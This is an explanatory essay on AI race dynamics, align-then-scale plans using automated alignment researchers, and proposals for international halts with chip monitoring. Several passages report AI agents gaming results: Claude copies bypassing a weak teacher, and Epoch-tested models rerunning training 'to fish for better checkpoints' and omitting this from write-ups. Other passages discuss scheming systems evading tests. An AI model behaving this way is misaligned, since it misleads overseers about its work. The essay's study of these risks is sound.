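In later models, developers can observe one another and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, below 1, whatever the firms do. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

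The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would leave racing from the safety threshold worth the same to the firms.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together instead of staying at the threshold.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and staying at the threshold are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
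- Above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer stable, but staying at the threshold is. This cutoff is the profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, for example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour restraint. But the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to slow them down might still be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about other people's losses.

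Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a time L, it can race at full speed and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can last only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten this delay. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about information because its teams choose only once, so they mostly use knowledge of a rival's position to judge how careful they can be without losing. When firms can respond to each other, they can use the same knowledge to punish cheating.

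In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that cannot restart once they stop. They find that if monitoring is very noisy, racing forever can be self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. If monitoring is precise enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the risk of catastrophe gives nobody a reason to wait, however bad the catastrophe would be. It would hit every player equally, so the risk cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting. In the two-country example, this reasoning works if the rival is certain to rush and the risk is the same whoever finishes first. Going slow is then worth 0.4 times the chance of survival, and rushing is worth 0.7 times the same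 chance, so rushing is better at any risk short of certain extinction. But if the rival might also hold back, the risk no longer cancels out, because a country's choice affects whether anyone builds the system too soon.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one developer can achieve alone. In the model, three labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Labs that race spend 50% on capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

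If only one lab slows to the pace of that rule, which allows almost no capability research, the other two reduce the share of their research devoted to capabilities from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about 27% as large as the one the common rule achieves. A racing lab counts only its own third of the hazard its speed adds, and it also wants to win the commercial prize. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 33 times as much hazard as the common rule would require. Adding labs makes competition worse, and the risk rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four.

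These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan set the strength of the competition so that labs would spend 50% on research. The 75% risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan notes that Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. If the risk from racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

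The models also differ on whether a promise to slow down can hold. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge fails because each lab would gain by breaking it, and the others couldn't punish the breach because labs choose one research share for the whole period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a renewed race can keep both firms to a slower pace. The assumption that firms can respond to a breach seems more realistic for companies that can change their plans from month to month, but only if they would find out about the breach in time.

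A rival also has to believe the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. Two of the problems it identifies also apply to slowdowns. A penalty for breaking the promise that looks large today may seem trivial to someone who expects AI to make them far more powerful, and a sincere leader may have a less sincere successor. Partial trust can still help. With the payoffs in the two-country table, raising a rival's confidence in your restraint from 50% to 60% would change its best choice.

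### Burning a lead

A developer that burns its lead, by slowing down while it is still ahead, can gain no more time than the lead itself. *Racing to the Precipice* models this limit in a simple form. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. The average lead is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five. More competitors therefore leave the leader with less time, and Carlsmith warns that leads may be short if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to get a lead to burn.

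How long a lead lasts also depends on how much of it comes from having more computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Ho and colleagues' uncertainty range is wide, at 5 to 14 months per halving, which puts the first figure between about 17 months and almost four years. A pause could slow these efficiency gains by reducing the number of experiments, while AI systems that do research could speed them up. A rival with similar computing power that is only a few months behind would catch up much sooner.

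A developer can use the same lead only once, so it must choose when. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* discusses pausing once AI systems are capable enough for the developer to hand work over to them. Continuing to that level probably carries a substantial risk of an AI takeover before the pause. The alternative is to pause earlier, when the developer might not be able to control anything smarter. According to the roadmap, some extra risk in the earlier stages is probably worth accepting because it leaves more time to make the handover safe. This argument is similar to Bostrom's case for a late pause and has the same weakness, which is that a developer may lose control before the pause starts.

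The leader also gives up a commercial advantage by slowing down. In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level. The leader can have more reason to give up its advantage if it expects its rivals to show restraint once they catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a firm with a small lead that slows to the pace of safety progress until its rival draws level. If both firms then keep to that pace, they avoid disaster permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a short period of safety and then has to race without its lead. In that case its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing all along.

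### Dropping out

A developer that drops out of the race restrains itself indefinitely, but any protection this gives lasts only until a rival reaches a dangerous level of capability.

Dropping out may not lower the risk. In Carlsmith's example, if both countries rush and each is equally likely to finish first, the average risk of extinction is 55%. If the safer country drops out, the risk rises to 60%. But if both would otherwise finish their systems, and either system could independently cause extinction, dropping out lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. The effect depends on whether another project adds a new danger or only changes who finishes first. In Gan's model, every lab adds its own hazard, which is one reason a single lab's restraint helps there.

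Dropping out can also help by reducing the pressure on others. With five teams, full enmity, μ = 2 and no information about capabilities, the risk in *Racing to the Precipice* falls from 60% to 50% if one team leaves. But the model treats all teams as equally careful in that case. If only the most cautious developers leave, those still racing may be people who take the danger less seriously.

A developer that leaves the AI race can move its staff and computing power to safety research, but it loses the chance to use a lead over its rivals later to slow down for safety work, and probably loses much of its revenue. It may also lose access to the most capable models, which would limit the alignment research it can do.

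Some developers instead make their restraint depend on what others do, and Anthropic's scaling policy includes clauses about competitors. In the two-country example, a country does best by going slow if its rival does and rushing if it doesn't. But the country has to be able to see what its rival is doing, and someone has to slow down first, because if every developer waits for the others, they all keep racing.

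## Solve alignment first, then scale

A developer that makes its restraint depend on its rivals may never slow down. Align-then-scale avoids this problem at the start, because a research team can begin work without anyone else's agreement. In the older version of this approach, people work out a theory of alignment before anyone builds dangerous systems. In the newer version, developers build AI just capable enough to do alignment research, hold capabilities at that level while the AI does that research, and scale further once the research has succeeded.

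### Theory before systems

With a good theory of alignment, developers could determine before training a system whether it will pursue what they intend. Tests on existing models cannot reliably show this, since a technique that is safe with one model may not be safe with the next. Supporters of theory-first alignment compare each advance made without such a theory to rolling a die whose odds get a little worse every time.

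The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders now favour a pause, spent years on this kind of theory. Its researchers studied how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, and how to design an agent that lets people correct it. In 2024 the institute announced that it would prioritise policy and communications because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The theory-first version does not restrain capabilities while the theorists work, so it fails if they are too slow.

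AI might speed up the mathematical work on alignment. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told the company's model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. METR lists Anthropic's result among discoveries that AI models seem to have made without expert prompting, but warns that simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution. With alignment, choosing the problem may be most of the work. A computer can check that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that a formal definition of "what people intend" captures what people intend, or that a real neural network meets the theorem's assumptions.

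### Building the researcher first

In the newer version, developers first have to reach the right level of capability. If an AI system is much worse than human researchers at open-ended conceptual work, running more copies of it will not help much, because such work is hard to split into small tasks. A far more capable system is also better at scheming (behaving well in tests while secretly pursuing other aims). Developers could stop at a safer level if they found a way to improve conceptual reasoning without improving everything else. They have little commercial reason to try, since customers cannot easily compare models on research that takes years to judge.

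The developers then check whether the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy. They can stage situations where a system appears able to misbehave unobserved, pay outsiders to look for signs of misalignment, and see how the system's week-long plans turn out. If they find nothing, the system may be trustworthy, or it may be scheming well enough to evade the tests. It may also have no hidden aims but produce poor work that looks good, in areas where even experts disagree about quality.

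Once satisfied, the developers move computing power from training stronger models to running the automated researchers and their experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that thousands of automated researchers working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours.

The next step is to hand over more of the work to AI, which speeds up research but makes it harder to supervise. Advocates of an early handover imagine a careful company whose reckless rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself. If the careful company needs research that would take people 25 to 125 years, its AI researchers have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people to finish in that time. They might do this by thinking 50 times faster, never sleeping and running in 100,000 copies. But if people have to understand and check the results,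 the gain might be only tenfold, even with AI help. On these assumptions, the company has to stop checking most of the work and rely on its earlier tests. If those tests missed a scheming system, that system would be training its own successors. However, the estimate of 25 to 125 years is a guess, and if the job needs only a tenfold speedup, people can keep checking.

Finally, the developers resume scaling when they have an alignment method they trust for the next level of capability. They do not need a method for superintelligence yet, because the next generation of AI researchers can work on aligning the generation after it. The risk is that a flaw passes from one generation to the next, and people become less able to find it as the systems and the research get harder to follow.

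### Why keep scaling in the meantime

This version lets developers build quite capable systems before most of the alignment work begins. The main argument for it is that people can only study alignment properly on systems close to the dangerous ones. Bostrom makes one form of this argument, that a burst of safety gains would follow the arrival of AGI. The obvious reply is that scaling up to those systems also shortens the time left to study them.

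Alignment researchers argued about this trade-off in 2023. One side held that faster progress now leads to slower progress later, because it uses up an overhang. Suppose developers make AI a year better than it would otherwise be at this point. Dangerous AI might arrive only half a year earlier, because growth in investment, chip production and the supply of trained researchers takes its own time. The world then loses a year of safety work on weak models but gets half a year back later, on stronger ones. If a year of work near the dangerous level is worth v times a year now, the change in useful safety work is:

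0.5v − 1

The two effects cancel when late work is twice as valuable as present work (v = 2). If it is ten times as valuable, the world gains the equivalent of four years of present work. The researcher who gave the half-year example thought much of the field's work at the time was worth a tenth or less of work done close to a catastrophe. But he still thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

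The other side replied that closing an overhang is the same activity as discovering new capabilities, and that small early gains compound into a much earlier catastrophe. The claim about compounding is wrong for simple exponential growth, where a sudden doubling of capability brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, one doubling time. A better objection is that the half-year is regained only if somebody would have closed the overhang anyway and the improved models do not attract extra money and talent. Investment in AI has grown so much since 2023 that the second condition looks doubtful.

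The argument that scaling gives researchers better models to study also gets weaker as models improve. If current models are already much better to study than earlier ones, as Amodei thinks, there is less reason to keep scaling for that purpose.

### OpenAI's superalignment programme and what followed

In July 2023, OpenAI began the best-known attempt to solve alignment before scaling. It announced a team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team gave itself four years to build a human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to the podcast AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike considered aligning the next model substantially easier than aligning superintelligence directly.

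The programme lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote at the time that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the pledge, which covered only resources for research. OpenAI never promised to stop scaling until the research succeeded.

Leike moved to Anthropic, where he is one of the authors of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. That work takes up a problem his old team had studied, called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak AI model acts as the teacher of a stronger one, as people would have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. The researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

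PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model at its best − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing ideas and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of AI work and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The best method still worked well on mathematics, at 0.94, but reached only 0.47 on coding. When the human researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, they found no statistically significant improvement. The Claude copies had exploited features specific to the models and data they were given.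 Some also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, which bypassed the weak teacher.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader experiment. Claude tried to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy, by searching the literature, proposing training methods and testing them. Depending on the failure, its methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score. For deception, they closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. These researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours Claude.

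Anthropic then came close to testing the central step of the superalignment plan, in which a weaker system aligns a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap using just over 2,000 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

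This is the best evidence so far that AI can do useful alignment work, but the scores come from benchmarks and simulated conversations. Some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. A scheming system could also score well. Anthropic kept developing stronger models during these experiments. In practice, alignment research now runs alongside capability research, without a pause in capability work until alignment is solved.

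### How well AI does research unsupervised

Anthropic chose the weak-to-strong problem because the AI researchers can measure their progress on it with a score, but the company says that most alignment problems are much less neat. Two other evaluations from 2026 better show how AI systems perform on a whole research project.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to each invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

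On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

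Newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. Carrying out even an existing idea was therefore difficult for these models too.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on projects that had no score to maximize. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing power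 for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents added caveats but never rethought the research. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

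The persona question is close to alignment research. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. An alignment team could use a result like that, but someone on the team would have to recognise which of the agent's findings were worth keeping.

The two evaluations reached different conclusions about the agents' honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to game the results, and their agents dropped attractive claims that the data did not support. Epoch's models behaved worse, perhaps because they were under pressure to raise a score. If so, scoring AI agents on alignment research gives them something to game, but they have trouble recognising good work without a score.

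Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that AI had written the submissions. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their known position in the debate about self-improving AI could influence their work. The findings may also go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a Stanford project that retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most had disappeared or become much weaker within 15 months. The agents' weaknesses remained in November, though, when Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research problems. The agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success, and all five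 models fell short of the target.

For align-then-scale, the important quantity is how much of the work still needs people. Kapoor and Narayanan apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to AI research in general. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times faster and the rest stays at human speed, the overall speedup is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose AI does its part of the research a hundred times faster than people would. If that part is half of the work, research goes only about twice as fast. If it is 90%, research goes about nine times as fast. The company in the early-handover example needs a speedup of at least 100, which is possible only if people keep less than 1% of the work, however fast the AI researchers are. At present, people would have to keep far more than that, including most of the judgement about what is worth doing.

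### Safety work that raises capability

Alignment research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, began largely as alignment research and then helped turn language models into popular products. Weak-to-strong supervision could also increase capabilities. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how well the strong model performs, so a method that raises it gets more capability out of the same model.

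In the 2023 exchange, one participant estimated that this side effect cancels only 1% to 10% of the value of safety work, and leaned towards 1%. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, and others would often make the same discoveries soon afterwards. Refusing to work on the 30% of topics with the largest side effects would reduce the field's output by more than 30%, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

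The estimate is reasonable for a small group of human researchers, but an AI system that can do alignment research can also do capability research, and its developer only has to change the instructions. Capability research is also easier to automate because it more often has a clear score, while alignment, by Anthropic's account, more often involves "fuzzier" problems. Automation could therefore raise C faster than S. The hold on capabilities is meant to prevent this by reserving the automated researchers for safety work until S catches up. Without the hold, building an automated alignment researcher may bring the danger closer.

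### Research that people cannot check

Epoch's staff found the inflated results by going through the models' records, and anyone who read only the finished papers could easily have missed them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described. This benchmark, from Carnegie Mellon University and American national laboratories, gives agents a research direction chosen by the scientist who wrote the original paper. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), 114 of the agents' 135 papers had integrity problems, and none met all the scientists' criteria.

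An honest mistake in alignment research could be as harmful as sabotage if a developer relied on it when deciding to scale up. Anthropic also worries about an "alien science", in which AI systems doing research develop ideas so unfamiliar that people can no longer tell whether they are sound.

The most hopeful reply is that AI can do the checking too. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many errors AI systems find in studies that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models found about 30%. Eighteen months later, one model found 99% of the errors in a set of papers with one error each. If the same happened in alignment research, human checking would slow it much less. But policy evaluation has well-known methods and familiar kinds of error, which the researchers could list in advance. Alignment researchers have no comparable list for systems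 that nobody has built. An AI checker might also share the blind spots of the AI whose work it checks or, if both are scheming, that AI's aims.

Kirgis and colleagues offer weaker support. Their AI reviewers noticed the serious faults but mixed them in with many minor ones, so the agents gave the serious ones no special weight. Because both papers were poor, nobody can tell whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

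Wen and colleagues expect people in alignment research to shift from coming up with ideas to designing the tests that automated researchers work against. If AI took over the well-defined problems, people would have more time for vague ones. They also hope that better weak-to-strong methods will let people train AI to judge work that has no simple score. Such methods would remove much of the difficulty, but relying on them makes the plan depend on solving a large part of the problem early. The one attempt to transfer a method to a production model made no measurable difference.

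### Nothing makes rivals wait

A developer can carry out most of these steps, except the hold, while competing as usual. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a company could gain a decisive advantage by automating AI research first, so companies have strong incentives to take people out of the process. OpenAI says its researchers already use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, and Anthropic says people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, as The Decoder reported. If one company paused to use its AI researchers only for safety, its rivals would still use theirs to build the next model.

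One answer is that the wait could be very short. Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to find a method that nearly matched Anthropic's alignment training. If AI models could do the same for each new generation, a lead of a few weeks would be enough. Rivals would not have to wait either, because they could copy a published method that needs only 2,000 examples. Anthropic has released the software behind its August experiment so that others can align their own models. This answer works if the remaining problems resemble the ones with benchmarks. If they resemble the projects in Kirgis and colleagues' evaluation, the wait could be long, and nobody would know in advance how long.

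Even an alignment method that requires few extra resources protects people only if every developer uses it, or if the careful developers' AI is strong enough to defend against AI built without it.

Carlsmith nonetheless disagrees with people who would give up technical safety work and campaign only for restraint. He thinks it is well worth trying to make automated alignment researchers safe, even for people who expect alignment to be hard. But he also wants the world to be able to slow AI development. In scenarios where humanity survives only if it slows down, he writes, opponents of restraint are in effect saying that "our plan is to die".

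## Restrain first, then solve alignment

Restraining AI capabilities first and then solving alignment requires a halt that binds nearly everyone who could build a dangerous system. Advocates' proposals for such a halt range from a short open letter to a draft treaty.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It proposed that the laboratories use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

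Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a much longer halt. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. According to Carlsmith, they compare the effort they have in mind to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars.

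MIRI's governance team has worked out how governments might do this. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, separates the Halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping AI development on demand. Governments could build the switch before they agree whether to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then set out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

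Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass.

| Proposal | What stops | Who must stop | What ends the halt |
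|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months pass; laboratories write shared safety rules meanwhile |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Development of superintelligence | Every country | People with enhanced intelligence solve alignment |
| Halt scenario | Development and deployment of frontier systems | Every country | Justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophe |
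| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | A proven record in alignment research, controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project |
| Sanders–Casar Act | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; for a time, also systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more | Everyone subject to US law | For the pause, a staffed regulator with rules; the ban is permanent |

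### What the ban covers

Nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be before training it, so regulators need something they can measure, usually the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is about a quarter of what they estimate it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They admit that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, but they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

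The Sanders–Casar bill sets the level for its pause ten times higher. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). Because the conditions for ending the pause are administrative, it could end without any progress on alignment. After that, safety would depend on how strict the department's rules were.

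The bill's permanent ban covers systems that exceed human performance in most cognitive tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

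The ban also extends to any system with one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait on the list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors credit today's models with automating research in their press release. On that reading, the bill would make it illegal to develop, possess or fund systems that frontier developers already use, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary pause at the frontier. In November Casar also spoke in favour of a "skinny bill" against only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it.

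### Monitoring the chips

Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of power. A few companies control key steps in chip production, including ASML, which builds the manufacturing equipment, and TSMC, which makes the chips. A government can therefore find a large training project much more easily than a new idea.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. Owners of more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would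 need constant physical access, but tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of their work.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If training achieves half that rate, 16 chips need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Under the chip limit, a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models but not forbidden ones. A hundred hidden clusters working together could in principle complete a forbidden run in two weeks, although slow connections between them would waste much of their capacity.

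Scher and colleagues therefore reject the cheaper option of monitoring only new chips and waiting for them to outnumber the old ones. The danger depends on the number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total. They also doubt voluntary registration would reassure anyone, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

### Restricting research

Better training methods can make a model trained within the limits as capable as one that would now break them. The draft treaty therefore bans research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. It would allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers.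 Developers could use only approved methods in the monitored training runs, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about enforcing such a ban within one country. Governments already prohibit some biological and chemical weapons research, and a serious effort to enforce the law deters most people. He is much less hopeful about enforcing a ban between rival countries. The United States might be able to confirm that China was building no new data centres, but not that it had no secret team working on algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it, because the treaty had no effective verification.

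If states cannot check one another's research, each may continue its own in secret because it expects the others to do the same, even if they all believe in the danger. Carlsmith thinks surveillance strong enough to rule out secret research would be much scarier than monitoring chips.

### Punishing breaches

A national government can enforce restraint through its courts. The Sanders–Casar bill provides for up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors' summary also lists a "corporate death penalty". Reason magazine objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

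Countries have to enforce a treaty against one another. Scher and colleagues begin with export controls, diplomatic pressure and sanctions, but would let countries escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Carlsmith thinks any agreement may need to be backed by the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes, in case a member expels the inspectors. Members could even build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. The obvious danger is a war between great powers over a project that one side considers safe.

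Some people hope that the threat of sabotage could restrain AI without an agreement, because countries would hold back if they expected rivals to attack any project that got too far ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from getting the models, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere. Carlsmith calls the arrangement dangerously unstable, partly because a country might learn to defend itself against sabotage.

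Enforcement also has to be fast because the draft treaty leaves existing chips in use, so a country that openly broke it could quickly start a large training run. If members destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, and others would have much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep the benefits of current AI.

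### How long a pause can hold

Even a well-enforced pause leaks if someone outside it keeps improving algorithms. Suppose that the leader pauses and a hidden project has a fraction f of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every H months, the project catches up with the paused leader after:

t = H · log₂(1/f)

The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 gives about 27 months for a project with 10% of the leader's computing power and 53 months for one with 1%. Each tenfold reduction in computing power relative to the leader adds about 27 months.

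Other estimates of the rate are quite different. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 range of roughly twofold to sixfold efficiency gains per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports one direct check on 12 models of similar ability, in which the computing power needed fell fivefold a year.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% | Catch-up with 1% |
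|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 40 months | 80 months |
| 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |

The formula assumes that the hidden project's computing power stays constant. If it also doubles every year, the 27 months become 16. Chip controls stop f from rising, and limits on research lengthen H, so a regime that does only one of these gains less time than one that does both.

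A pause would itself probably slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people and chips would go into capability research. If the rate halved, the two waits would double to about four and a half and nine years. Automated research could have the opposite effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that improving algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. If AI tripled the rate, the waits would shrink to about nine and 18 months. There are signs of this. In November 2026, Reason reported an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic has huge numbers of chips, and a hidden project might not get the same benefit.

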